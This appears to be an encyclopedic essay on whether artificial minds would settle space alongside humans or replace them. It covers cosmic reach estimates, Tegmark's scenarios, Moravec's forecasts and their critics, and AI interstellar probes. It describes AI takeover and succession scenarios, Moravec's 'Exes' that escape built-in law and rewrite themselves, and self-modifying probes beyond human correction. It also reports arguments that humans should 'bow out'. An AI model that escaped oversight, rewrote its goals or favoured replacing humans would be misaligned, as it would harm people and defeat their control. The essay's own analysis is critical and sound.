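# Whether artificial minds could settle the universe together with humans or would replace them

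## What the question means and how much of the universe is within reach

Space settlement means living or working permanently beyond the Earth, first around the Sun and perhaps later around other stars and in other galaxies. Machines have a large advantage because they need no air, food or water, and a well-built one could lie dormant for the whole trip. Human bodies need all three, and the trip must either end within a lifetime or take place on a ship where generations can be born and die. If artificial minds become good enough to run a settlement by themselves, they could go where people can't. People might then go along in some form, stay behind on terms they can rely on, or disappear.

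A spacecraft carrying humans would probably be much heavier than one carrying only machines. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out what it would take to send a self-replicating probe (a craft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination and sends them on) to every galaxy within reach. A ship with human couples, life support and a factory would also count as such a probe, but it would weigh thousands of tons. The paper's preferred probe weighs 30 grams without its rocket. That figure is a guess about future engineering, and the paper keeps 500 tons, from a detailed 1980 design, as an upper limit. *The Edges of Our Universe*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2021), adds that craft would have to survive for millions of years between groups of galaxies, which would be especially hard for humans.

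### The main terms

An *artificial mind* is a human-made system that thinks and acts for itself, whether or not it feels anything. An example is a program that flies a probe, chooses where to land it and repairs it without instructions from Earth. A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computers and is assumed, for the sake of argument, to have experiences or interests. A simulated person who enjoys living in a simulated city would be one, if such a person is possible.

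An *upload* is a digital mind made by copying a particular human brain. Suppose a clinic scans an astronaut's brain and the copy runs on the ship's computer while the astronaut stays on Earth. Philosophers dispute whether the copy is human, and the answer determines whether a fleet carrying only uploads would count as humanity settling space. Uploads would add very little mass to a ship. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 100 terabytes for the connections in one brain. At that rate, a gram of diamond that used two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros could store as many uploads as Britain has people.

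A *superintelligence* is an artificial mind far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, since it can only play chess, but a system that was better than every physicist at research and every diplomat at negotiation might. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI's goals match what its makers or humanity want. If an AI were told to settle as many stars as possible and took the Earth apart for building material, it would be very capable but badly aligned.

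### The range of outcomes

In *shared expansion*, humans and artificial minds both settle space, and humans keep a lasting share and a say. In a *partition*, humans keep the Earth or some other region and machines take the rest. In *succession*, machines inherit the future and humans cease to exist or to matter, with or without their consent. In a *takeover*, machines seize control against human wishes. These categories overlap because "takeover" describes only how power changes hands. A takeover can end in succession, or in something like a partition if the machines leave people a reserve.

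The physicist Max Tegmark gave a longer list in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises its twelve scenarios in a sentence each. Two are close to shared expansion: a libertarian utopia, where property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences, and an egalitarian utopia, where humans, cyborgs and uploads live together with a guaranteed income and no property. Under the "benevolent dictator" and the "protector god", people live well and have a share, but an AI is in control, openly in the first case and secretly in the second. With the "enslaved god", humans confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or harm. In "descendants", AIs replace humans who regard them as worthy children, which is succession by consent. "Conquerors" and "zookeeper" are takeovers in which AI gets rid of all humans or keeps a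 few in unhappy captivity. The other four fall outside the range because something stops the race to superintelligence: a gatekeeper AI that exists to block rivals, a surveillance state, a return to pre-technological life, or human self-destruction. The study guide SuperSummary's *Chapter 5 Summary & Analysis* sorts the twelve into peaceful coexistence, human extinction and prevention of superintelligence. Partition has no clear counterpart in these lists, since Conn's summaries distinguish the scenarios mainly by who rules and hardly at all by who lives where.

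### Why distant galaxies slip out of reach

Humans and artificial minds could share or fight over only a finite part of the universe, because space is expanding. Galaxies recede from one another, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast, like marks on a stretching rubber band. Gravity holds the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies of its Local Group together, so those stay reachable, but the distances between such groups keep growing. In the standard cosmological model, those distances will eventually double every 12 billion years.

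The effect on a traveller is easier to see on a map drawn at today's distances. Light crosses one light-year of space per year, but once the universe has doubled in size, that light-year covers only half a light-year on the map, and after the next doubling only a quarter. If distances doubled every 12 billion years starting now, light would cross about 8.7 billion light-years of the map in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, and 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that. The total would approach 17.3 billion light-years (12 billion divided by the natural logarithm of 2) but never reach it. Ord's full calculation, which uses the measured amounts of matter and dark energy, gives 16.5 billion light-years.

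Cosmologists call the edge of that sphere the event horizon. No craft or signal that leaves now can get past it, however long it travels. Telescopes can in principle see much further, out to 46.4 billion light-years, because the light arriving today set off when everything was closer together. Cubing the ratio of the two distances, 16.5 to 46.4, shows that anyone starting from Earth could still affect about 4.5 percent of the observable universe. About three more galaxies pass out of reach each year. The Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of very remote galaxies, consists mostly of objects that are already past the horizon, according to the encyclopedia article *The Expanding Universe* (2025).

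A traveller can still reach some galaxies that recede faster than light, because the space behind the traveller stretches too. Textbooks sometimes get this wrong. Recession passes the speed of light at about 14.4 billion light-years, well inside the horizon.

A smaller limit matters more for anyone who hopes to keep control from home. Once a craft goes beyond 8.2 billion light-years, half the full reach, neither it nor any message it sends from there can ever return. Ord puts about 2 billion galaxies inside this limit, out of roughly 20 billion within reach. So in about nine in ten reachable galaxies, nobody on Earth could ever find out what the settlers did or correct it. The settlers would have to keep any promise to humans about those galaxies without supervision.

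All of this assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. The measurements Ord cites are consistent with this to within about 10 percent. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, the number of reachable galaxies would have no limit. If it strengthened, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

### How many stars

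Two published estimates of the number of reachable stars differ by a factor of 2.5 to 250. Ord gives 10²¹ to 10²³, while Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online reference work, gives about 4 × 10²⁰ without a derivation. The Arbital figure is probably based on Armstrong and Sandberg, who count 4.13 billion galaxies within reach of probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light. A forum summary of their paper, *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, suggests 100 billion stars as a reasonable average for a galaxy, and multiplying the two numbers gives about 4 × 10²⁰.

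Some of the gap comes from speed. Ord counts everything that light could reach, whereas the expansion of the universe slows the probes as they coast, so they get only about 13.3 billion light-years, which encloses roughly half the volume. Armstrong and Sandberg also use a figure of 170 billion "bright" galaxies in the observable universe, while Ord, working from a later survey, gets 400 billion. These two differences account for the step from 4 billion reachable galaxies to 20 billion. The rest of the gap comes from uncertainty about how many stars an average galaxy holds, because galaxies vary so widely in size.

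The top of Ord's range looks too high on his own figures. He takes the average star to have half the Sun's mass, so 10²³ stars would have a mass of about 10⁵³ kilograms, which is the mass-energy he gives for the entire region, including dark energy. A figure near 10²¹ stars is more plausible, and the two estimates almost agree at that figure.

On either count, a partition leaves humans with a very small fraction of what is reachable. If people kept the solar system, they would have one star out of at least 4 × 10²⁰. If they kept the whole Milky Way, with its 250 billion stars, they would still have less than a billionth of the total. That may be plenty for the people concerned, but whether it is a fair share depends partly on who else there is to share with.

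### Why most future minds would be digital

The number of lives a star can support depends on the kind of life. In *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) starts with biological humans. He assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years, each living a century. That averages 10¹⁵ lives per star. With 10²⁰ stars, the total is 10³⁵, which matches the figure that Pablo (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports from Bostrom's later work. Rotating habitats in open space would raise the total by many orders of magnitude, because people would no longer depend on the surfaces of planets.

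Computers raise it much further. A *Dyson sphere* is a shell or swarm of solar collectors around a star, and its power could run simulated minds. Arbital has the simplest version of the sum:

- One star's output could drive about 10⁴² computer operations per second.
- A human brain, at 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per synapse per second, needs about 10¹⁶.
- Division gives 10²⁶ minds running at once, which Arbital cuts to a minimum of 10²⁵.

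The planet in Bostrom's example holds 10⁹ people at once. Computing can therefore support 10¹⁶ times as many people per star, and it can also use the 90% of stars without a suitable planet.

These numbers are very rough (Arbital calls them "extreme handwaving"). Bostrom assumes more efficient computers and estimates at least 10⁸⁵ operations in total, enough for 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives according to *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion guide to the book. Arbital's total is equivalent to about 10⁵² century-long lives, which is a million times fewer but still 10¹⁷ times the planet-based total. Alien civilisations, which Bostrom assumes are absent, could drastically reduce the number of available stars, but that would shrink the biological and digital totals by the same proportion.

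The weak point is the assumption about what the settlers want. Most future minds would be digital if somebody settles space in order to run minds and if such programs can have experiences, which some people doubt. Settlers could also leave most of space alone. Ord suggests that a civilisation which found the universe full of simple life might turn to exploration and stewardship. One commenter on *How big is the cosmic endowment* objects that a tally of human-sized lives would measure very little if digital beings were copyable and close to immortal, or lived as swarms with no clear individuals. Still, for anyone who wants as many good lives as possible, supporting biological humans would be an inefficient way to use a star's energy.

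### Four questions for every case

Two useful questions for comparing forecasts and plans for this future are who travels and who decides. The travelers could be biological humans, uploads, embryos that machines raise on arrival, or machines alone. The decision-makers could be voters, a government, a company, a superintelligence, or whoever launches first.

Several things might keep humans part of the settlement once machines can manage without them. Law could do it, as in Tegmark's libertarian utopia, if somebody can enforce property rights against the machines, which would be the stronger party. Trade could also do it for as long as humans own something that machines want, such as land. Machines might care about people for their own sake, but that depends entirely on alignment. Dependence works while machines still need human labor or permission, and it weakens with every improvement in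 the machines. Finally, if people become digital themselves, no separate group is left to push aside, though this only reassures those who think an upload is still the person.

The remaining question is what this means for the long-term future, especially whether it leads to a *lock-in*, an arrangement that nobody can change once it is in place. A lock-in on bad terms would be a disaster, but an arrangement that can still change is also risky. Ord points out that over billions of years a civilisation's values could drift so far that one might say it had not survived and that new civilisations had replaced it. Shared expansion could therefore turn into succession even if nobody seized control.

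## Moravec's forecast that robots take space and humans keep the Earth

In articles and books written between 1978 and 2000, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast in detail how people would keep the Earth while machines took space. He expected this partition to end with machines succeeding humans, and he thought people should be glad of that.

### Why machines get space

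Moravec (1978) begins his forecast in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* by comparing the costs of two space programmes. Apollo put people on the Moon for 40 billion dollars, while Viking landed machines on Mars for one billion. The Viking landers had little intelligence, but they stayed for years. He argued that if they had been as capable as people, we would have learned far more about Mars from them than we did about the Moon from Apollo.

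Moravec expected humans to settle space too, at first as supervisors of machines. But keeping a person alive there is expensive, so companies would use more machinery per person than on Earth, and the ratio would rise as the machines improved. Eventually robot factories in the asteroids would mine ore, refine it and build more robots. The factories would grow exponentially as long as they built machines faster than the old ones wore out. Human settlers would account for a shrinking share of the activity in space, even if their number didn't fall, until machines passed them in intelligence and left them behind.

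Moravec saw no way to stop this. He argued that a country that gave up automation would lose to its rivals in war or trade, and that if all of humanity gave it up, a virus or an asteroid would eventually kill everyone. The second argument is odd, because he warns in the same article that intelligent machines threaten human existence by competing for the same niche. He was choosing between two ways for humans to end, and he preferred the one in which their culture continues.

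### How people would live on robot industry

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, predicts that robots on Earth will take over farming and manufacturing, leaving almost everyone to earn a living by amusing or serving other people. A hairdresser can buy food only if money flows back from the food industry, but its robot workers would not pay for services such as haircuts. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford.

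Moravec's remedy is to tax robot companies and pay out the money as pensions. He expected this to happen because the companies' owners would be a small minority, and everyone else would outvote them. Voters would lower the retirement age step by step until people were retired from birth. By then the companies would have no human staff, and most of their income would come from human customers. Only humans could vote, which he counted among the very few advantages they would still have.

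Votes are of little use if companies can ignore the law, so Moravec wanted to build the law into the machines. In his design, one part of a robot company's mind makes plans and predicts their results, and a much simpler part scores them as good or bad. Legislators would write corporate law into the scoring part, including human rights and limits on monopoly. A company built this way might see how to cheat on its taxes, but its scoring part would rate that plan as bad. It could still find creative readings of the rules, which people would have to correct over time. If a company went rogue anyway, the built-in law would require the others to cut off its services or use force against it.

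Today we would call this an alignment plan, and the pensions depend entirely on it. The companies would be far more intelligent than the voters, so they would keep paying only as long as they wanted to.

### How space escapes the law

Moravec expected the same taxes to push industry off the planet. Voters would heavily tax large and dangerous facilities, while companies would need ever bigger research projects to win over jaded customers. A company could avoid the taxes and still do the research by sending a small "seed" colony to an asteroid. The colony would grow into a laboratory using local material and energy, and send product designs back by radio.

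The laboratory stays under the law as long as its parent company survives. If the parent goes bankrupt, the laboratory has no customers, pays no taxes and answers to no voters. Its built-in laws would rarely apply so far from humans, and it could gradually rewrite itself.

Moravec would also let people leave Earth. Those who stayed could improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan only within broad human limits, because a person who became a powerful robot would have no corporate law built in. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their legal standing as a human, including the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money for a comfortable homestead in space and complete freedom there. Moravec calls both these former humans and the orphaned company divisions "Exes".

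Moravec's scheme protects the Earth by sending the danger into space, and it also pays for the move. Moravec assured readers that superintelligence could grow in space for a very long time before it had much effect on the galaxy. That may be true, but a superintelligence growing among the asteroids would be much closer to the Earth than to the rest of the galaxy.

### Why competition turns matter into computation

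At first the Exes can grow by taking unclaimed asteroids. Moravec (1992) writes in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that as unclaimed material runs short, an Ex can get ahead mainly by doing more with the matter it already has, so it makes its parts smaller and faster, as computer makers have done. An Ex that turns a ton of metal into processors will invent and trade more than a neighbour that uses a ton of metal as a beam, and will eventually be able to buy the beam. Over time almost all the matter in settled space ends up storing useful data or taking part in a useful calculation.

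Moravec estimated how much such a "cyberspace" could hold:

- A brain takes less than 10¹⁵ bits, and a body with its surroundings perhaps a thousand times more, which makes 10¹⁸ bits per person.
- A city of a million people therefore takes 10²⁴ bits.
- The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. At 100 atoms per bit, they could store 10³⁰ such cities.

Those cities would contain 10³⁶ people, ten billion times the 10²⁶ minds that Arbital calculates one star could power at once. Moravec's figure is larger because it is based on storage rather than energy. By Arbital's figures, nearly all of his citizens would be stored but not running at any one time. Moravec's count must also include the atoms of the Sun, which has more than 99 percent of the solar system's mass, and taking the Sun apart would end the supply of sunlight.

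Moravec didn't expect much war. In Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, he said that fighting wastes energy and lets a third party consume what is left. But in the 1994 paper, neighbours absorb any Ex that fails to keep up and put its material to other uses. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth before converting.

All of this assumes that the machines keep competing. Participants at the NASA conference where Moravec presented the essay doubted that they would, according to the discussion notes printed with *Pigs in Cyberspace*. They asked whether a practically immortal being would keep a competitive drive left over from human markets. It might get bogged down in its own bureaucracy, or learn to stimulate its own pleasure and lose interest in everything else. Moravec's best available answer is selection, because even if most Exes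 were contented or lazy, the few that weren't would end up with most of the matter. But selection requires rivals, so this answer wouldn't apply if a single superintelligence controlled the solar system from the start.

### Children of the mind, and the offer of uploading

The idea that machines are humanity's children got its name from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec observes there that a person's genes usually survive in relatives and offspring, but much of what the person has learned dies. Machines could carry on that learning. In *Robot* (1999), he expects them to grow out of humanity, learn its skills and share its goals and values. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he concludes from this that people have a duty to give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". "Tame" superintelligences could look after humans for a while, as some grown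 children look after their parents, but the future would belong to the "wild" ones.

The comparison between robots and children is weakest on values. Human children resemble their parents partly because of genes that no upbringing can remove. A machine has only the values its makers manage to give it, and the Exes continually redesign themselves. Moravec thought each would keep a rarely changed "constitution" of basic principles, but that these constitutions would evolve by natural selection. Their resemblance to humans would therefore fade over time. Parents also die whether or not they have children, while the human species has no fixed lifespan. Present-day advocates of succession, such as the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, face the same difficulties.

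Moravec proposed uploading for people who didn't want their creations to upstage them. In the 1978 version, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and examines a clump of about 100 brain cells. It writes a program that imitates the clump and checks that the outputs match. The patient then gets a button that switches between the cells and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the cells and moves on to the next clump. At the end, the patient's mind runs on a computer, and the surgeon disconnects the old body.

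The mathematician Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, thought the button might prove nothing. A patient might not notice the loss of one small part of the brain, and as more was lost, there would be less of the patient left to notice anything. If computation alone doesn't produce consciousness, as Penrose believed, awareness could fade out while the program kept giving the right answers. Part of Penrose's complaint was that Moravec assumed the opposite without telling readers that the point was disputed.

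Even if uploading works, it doesn't do much for humanity. *Pigs in Cyberspace* compares an uploaded person among artificial minds to someone in a heavy diving suit among dolphins, because the upload must spend computing power simulating a body and a familiar world. To earn a living, it would drop the simulated body, then replace its slower mental processes with programs bought from the AIs. Moravec accepted that nobody could call the result human. Uploading may therefore let an individual continue, but only by joining the machines and gradually becoming one of them. People in the AI industry still find the idea attractive. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports a researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told guests that theirs was the last generation that would have to think about having children biologically.

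### Whether the partition can last

The 1994 paper discusses the defence of the Earth in only half a sentence, where Moravec suggests that the clauses that make law-abiding companies suppress outlaws might expand to cover threats from space. The defenders would then be the Earth's companies, which pay high taxes, split up when they get too big and spend much of their effort on pleasing people. The Exes have none of these burdens, and Moravec himself says that space will develop faster than the Earth.

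Even a small difference in growth rates would eventually be decisive. If the Exes' strength relative to the defenders rose by 10 percent a year (an invented figure), it would be almost 14,000 times greater after a century. Voters could let the defenders grow just as fast, but only by lifting the limits that make the defenders safe to have on Earth. They would also have to catch every escape, since one seed colony can grow to almost any size.

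Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules for robots that broke the first set, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec replied, and added that writing these laws well would be the most important thing humanity ever did. They were discussing companies on Earth. In space, he said, an orphaned research division would become "superintelligent wildlife", and its descendants would use up the matter around them and spread towards the Earth. He didn't think humanity would last long after that, though Platt quotes him as expecting the takeover to be "swift and painless". So in his account only good laws enforce the boundary, and they work only while the two sides are roughly matched.

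Concern for reputation might still restrain the stronger side. Moravec thought that beings with very long lives and enormous memories would gain from being trustworthy, because others would trade with them. This would protect humans only if they still had something to trade, and by then they might not. Reputation could also protect humans if the Exes judged each other by how they treated the weak, since any of them might fall behind one day. But Moravec doesn't argue this, and it fits badly with a world where the Exes absorb slow neighbours.

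The other motive is curiosity. Moravec expected the machines to care about humans as scientists care about the origin of life, and perhaps to recreate all of human civilisation in simulation. At the NASA conference he imagined a deal in which the machines took all the Earth's raw materials, including human bodies, and gave people a simulated world in exchange. Penrose thought no amount of computing power could reconstruct past people, because nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough to run it backwards. Even if it were possible, the simulated people would exist only as long as the machines stayed interested. They would have no vote and no territory, so the machines would have replaced humans even while preserving them in simulation.

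A partition might last longer if voters prevented ungoverned beings from arising. They could require companies to shut down their space divisions before going bankrupt, and they could refuse to pay people to become Exes. But they would then have to police the whole solar system, whereas Moravec's plan for keeping the Earth safe was to leave space alone. The scenario AI 2040 later proposed borders in space that were meant to be enforceable.

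### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was Moravec's harshest critic. He was famous for ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, and had fled Nazi Germany as a boy. Platt reports that Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. He explained why in a conversation from the late 1990s that Pörksen recorded in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*.

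Weizenbaum declined to argue about whether such robots were possible because he thought that debate only encouraged people to build them. He objected to the view of human beings behind the forecast. The people who committed the worst crimes of the twentieth century had first denied that their victims were human, and Nazi propaganda that called Jews vermin had made mass murder seem legitimate. Calling a person nothing more than an information-processing machine has a similar effect, he argued, because it makes people replaceable and their disappearance bearable. He accepted describing people as information processors for scientific purposes, as long as the description didn't imply that they were nothing more.

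Weizenbaum's objection doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, because an idea can degrade people and still be right about what machines will do. The comparison with the Nazis also leaves out that Moravec planned pensions for everyone and wanted nobody killed. But Weizenbaum has a point about Moravec's move from predicting this future to approving of it. When Platt spoke of "our demise", Moravec answered that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. That reply works only if a person is just a bundle of information that something else can carry, which Weizenbaum denied.

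Moravec was also rather casual about consent. When Platt asked about the rights of people who didn't want this future, Moravec said they would get used to it, and that the market would leave everyone free to buy a robot or not. But someone who buys a cleaning robot hasn't agreed that humans should give way to machines, and nobody in his forecast votes on that question.

### The 2000 symposium

In April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held a debate at Stanford University on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. According to Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), he had "stacked the deck" with speakers who were open to the idea of machine minds. So the panel argued mostly about what to do, and no one defended Penrose's doubts about consciousness.

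Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that the only realistic protection against engineered diseases, self-copying nanomachines and superintelligent robots was to give up developing them. He reasoned that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large teams, while these technologies depend mainly on knowledge, which spreads easily. According to the notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Moravec also thought the technologies were easy to develop, but he concluded that no ban could hold and that people would have to work together to avoid the bad consequences. Any company that made a process slightly better would grow at the expense of its competitors, he said, so the pressure to continue would never ease.

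Moravec also compared society to an immune system. If somebody made a dangerous disease, the world would put perhaps a thousand times as many people to work on a defence. The comparison is reasonable for a small group of terrorists, who are weaker than the society they attack. In his forecast for space, however, the attackers end up with the overwhelming advantage, so the comparison doesn't show that the Earth could defend itself.

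Others on the panel disagreed with him about the outcome. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, accepted the phrase "mind children" and said that parents must eventually let their children go, but he expected many kinds of intelligence to make humans freer without replacing them. John Holland, a pioneer of computer programs that evolve, doubted that software was improving nearly as fast as hardware. He wanted groups like those formed around the Manhattan Project to prevent irreversible mistakes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil mocked Joy during the afternoon but conceded near the end that going full speed ahead on everything was probably naive.

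Raj Reddy, who founded the institute where Moravec worked, rejected the whole forecast. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports his view that society wouldn't invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. That reason is much weaker now, because several companies say openly that they want to build AI that outperforms people. They have spent far more than a few billion dollars on it.

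### The forecasts and what happened

Moravec attached dates to many of his claims, so readers can check them. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978: truly smart machines by 2010 | Wrong |
| Platt, 1995: Moravec says European unemployment, which he puts at about 15 percent, will essentially never fall | Wrong: about 6 percent in the European Union in 2025 |
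| Moravec, 1994: robots that learn may become the largest industry on Earth, in the 2010s | Wrong |
| Moravec, 2000: robot vacuum cleaners that learn their way around a home and return to a dock to recharge and empty themselves | Right: the Roomba went on sale in 2002, and later models do all of this |
| Moravec, 2000: robots for almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 2000: personal computers match the brain's 100 million MIPS in two or three decades | Roughly right: a top graphics card for a home computer does about 100 trillion simple operations per second |

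Moravec repeatedly pushed back his date for human-level machines. In 1978 he put them 32 years away, in *Mind Children* forty years away, and in *Robot*, published in 1999, he gave the date as 2040. The date moved partly because his estimate of the computing power needed rose a hundredfold between 1978 and 2000, from a million MIPS to 100 million. Holland's doubt about software holds up fairly well against this record, since the robots didn't arrive on time even though the hardware roughly did.

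Events have also come in a different order than Moravec expected. He thought robots would master seeing and moving first, and acquire full reasoning only in the last of four generations, in the 2030s. Instead, AI systems that learned mostly from text now write and program fluently, while no general household robot is in common use. Moravec had already noted in 1994 that computers played chess at grandmaster level but no robot could handle the pieces as well as an average person. His tax could still work if office jobs are automated first, because it requires only that automated companies make a profit. But his self-reproducing factories in the asteroids need the mechanical skill that has been slowest to arrive. The delay gives voters more time to write the laws he wanted, but it doesn't make the partition more stable, because the argument that it is unstable depends only on the ungoverned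 side growing faster once it exists.

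## Robot ships that carry people or raise them on arrival

Some starship designers would send machines ahead to make a place livable, so that people can follow or grow up there, whereas Moravec's machines go into space and leave people at home. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, estimates how heavy such a machine would be, and Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, describe what it would have to do by itself. Andreas Hein is a spaceflight researcher and Stephen Baxter is a science-fiction writer, and their paper takes examples from both novels and engineering studies.

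The probe has to work alone because a radio message takes more than four years to reach even Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. If a probe there requested instructions, the answer would arrive almost nine years later.

### What each kind of probe must do alone

The simplest probe in the 2018 paper, the Explorer, steers itself, repairs faults and surveys planets that astronomers have already studied from home. It follows a fixed plan and can make spare parts only from designs it already has. Hein and Baxter argue that its performance would fall towards zero in surroundings that didn't resemble its training data. They based this on the image-recognition systems of 2018. Newer models cope better with unfamiliar tasks, but a planet that nobody has seen up close would still be a severe test for them.

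A Philosopher sets its own research goals. It might notice something unexpected, form a hypothesis, design an instrument to test it, and build copies of itself to send to other stars. Its software could be a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the new version will score higher on its goals. Such a program could also rewrite the goals. Hein and Baxter say it is an open question how anyone could be sure that it wouldn't take harmful actions. A Philosopher would also be years away from anyone who could correct it.

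A Founder finds and refines ore, designs habitats to suit local conditions, builds them and checks that they are safe. It might go on to change a planet's climate. Hein and Baxter think specialised AI could handle most probe missions, but that projects as complex as building a colony or transforming a planet would need AI with a broad range of abilities at or above the human level. A machine that can build a settlement for humans can also run one without them, so people who followed it would have a place there only because its goals included them.

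The Ambassador handles first contact with aliens. Hein and Baxter argue that it could never prove a more intelligent alien machine safe, because the proof would require a mind at least as capable as the one being checked. They add that humans may face the same difficulty when they reason about an AI smarter than themselves. If so, the people who send a Founder would have to rely on test results rather than proof of its safety. Hein and Baxter would collect those results by first having AI mine asteroids and build habitats in the solar system.

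### Building the habitat before people arrive

In Hein's design, a laser might accelerate the probe by pushing its sail, and magnetic and electric sails would slow it down near its destination. The probe parks close to the star, where its solar panels collect the most power, and only then switches on its main computer, so a simpler system would have to manage the ship during the voyage. The probe surveys the star system, makes more machines from local material, and then builds colonies or ships for the next star.

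Hein assumes that matching a human brain takes 10²⁰ operations per second, and that computers in 2050 will do 100,000 times as much per kilogram as a supercomputer he used for comparison. On these assumptions, the computer would weigh 40 tonnes. The solar cells would add 100 tonnes, the radiators that shed heat another 100, and everything else 20, for a total of 260 tonnes. With Arbital's figure of 10¹⁶ operations per second for the brain, the computer would weigh only 4 kilograms, and the solar cells and radiators would shrink with it.

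A human traveller needs about 100 tonnes of ship, so Hein's machine is no lighter than one person with life support. An AI mission could still save mass because one AI might be enough, while Hein cites an estimate that a crewed mission would have to take at least 20,000 people, which at 100 tonnes each comes to 2 million tonnes.

If a Founder travels ahead, the crewed ship doesn't need to carry a settlement. People could also wait to leave until the probe reports that the habitat works. The report would take just over four years to arrive from Alpha Centauri, which is short compared with the voyage. Hein and Baxter would let the probe's AI choose between colonies on a planet and colonies in open space, but people at home would still decide whether to go, a choice that people who begin life at the destination wouldn't have.

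### Growing a population from embryos

A "seedship" carries human embryos, or the means to make them, and no adults. The mission would go roughly like this:

1. Store the embryos. Clinics already freeze human embryos and keep them usable for decades. But the voyage could last thousands of years, and cosmic rays might damage the DNA.
2. Build a home. Robots would have to put up a settlement and start growing food before the first birth. No existing machine can do this from raw materials.
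3. Bring the embryos to birth in artificial wombs. Researchers have grown human embryos in the laboratory for 13 days, and a number of countries forbid going past 14. Other devices can support a fetus late in development, but nobody has taken even an animal from embryo to birth this way.
4. Supply the microbes that people need to stay healthy. Babies normally pick these up from their mothers and surroundings, and biologists don't fully understand how a healthy mixture develops.
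5. Raise the children to adulthood. One proposal from 2012 would use androids that can talk and give physical contact. Computers can now hold long conversations, but no machine has brought up a child.

After that, the colonists could have children in the usual way, if there were enough of them to avoid inbreeding.

In a more advanced version, people at home could transmit genomes as data, at the speed of light, to a Founder already in place, which would build the DNA on site. Machines can already make short stretches of DNA from a computer file, but they are far from able to make a complete human genome.

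Raising the children is probably the hardest step. Deaf children in Nicaragua developed their own sign language in the 1970s, which shows that children can create some culture without adults teaching it, but those children lived among adults. Hein and Baxter report a prediction by the paleoanthropologist Ian Tattersall that a group of infants with no adults at all would develop abnormally and die out. Children with machine parents would be better off than those infants, but nobody knows how much of a human parent's role a machine could fill.

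### Whether anyone should do it

The main ethical objection to a seedship is that it deliberately creates children who will have no human parents or community. If their upbringing goes wrong, nobody can come to help. Hein and Baxter insist on testing a probe's abilities before launch, but their list of tests, which includes mining, construction and translation, doesn't mention childcare. A realistic test would require machines on Earth to raise real children with no human contact, which no ethics committee should approve. Machine upbringing would therefore be tried for the first time on the children of the first seedship.

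A defender could reply that these children would otherwise never exist, so the mission doesn't wrong them as long as their lives are worth living. This reply is much more persuasive when the alternative is human extinction, as in several of the novels that Hein and Baxter discuss, than when somebody launches the mission because it is cheaper than sending adults.

The designers would also have to decide whose DNA to send and what the children should believe. All parents pass on a language and some values without asking, but the designers would be choosing for a whole society, with no neighbours or dissenting relatives to offer alternatives. A cult could send its own embryos and curriculum. Not teaching any values wouldn't solve the problem. In James Hogan's novel *Voyage from Yesteryear* (1982), robots raise the first children without human authority and give them everything for free, and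 the children form a society with no hierarchy and no idea of restricting the supply of goods. The novel is fiction, but the accidents of such a childhood could plausibly shape a culture as much as any lesson.

The AI on a seedship would be the first generation's parent, teacher, employer and government. Its makers could program it to hand over control once the children grew up, but nobody within light-years could enforce that. The colonists could thrive and still never have a say in important decisions.

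### Uploads as passengers

Hein counts uploaded human minds among the minds a probe could carry. An upload doesn't need a womb or an upbringing. A simulated world, or the ship's sensors and robots, would replace the body's senses and movements.

Uploads are light to store, but the computers needed to run them may be heavy. By Hein's figures, each upload would need a 40-tonne computer in 2050, so running 20,000 at once would take 800,000 tonnes of computers, not including power and cooling. But they could take turns running, or stay in storage until the probe had built more computers. They also wouldn't need a minimum population to avoid inbreeding.

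An upload could travel as a signal once a receiving station exists. Hein and Baxter suggest that AI could move between probes this way at the speed of light, learning from each star system in turn. A passenger sent to Alpha Centauri as a signal would notice no time passing, but the original would remain at home unless someone deleted it.

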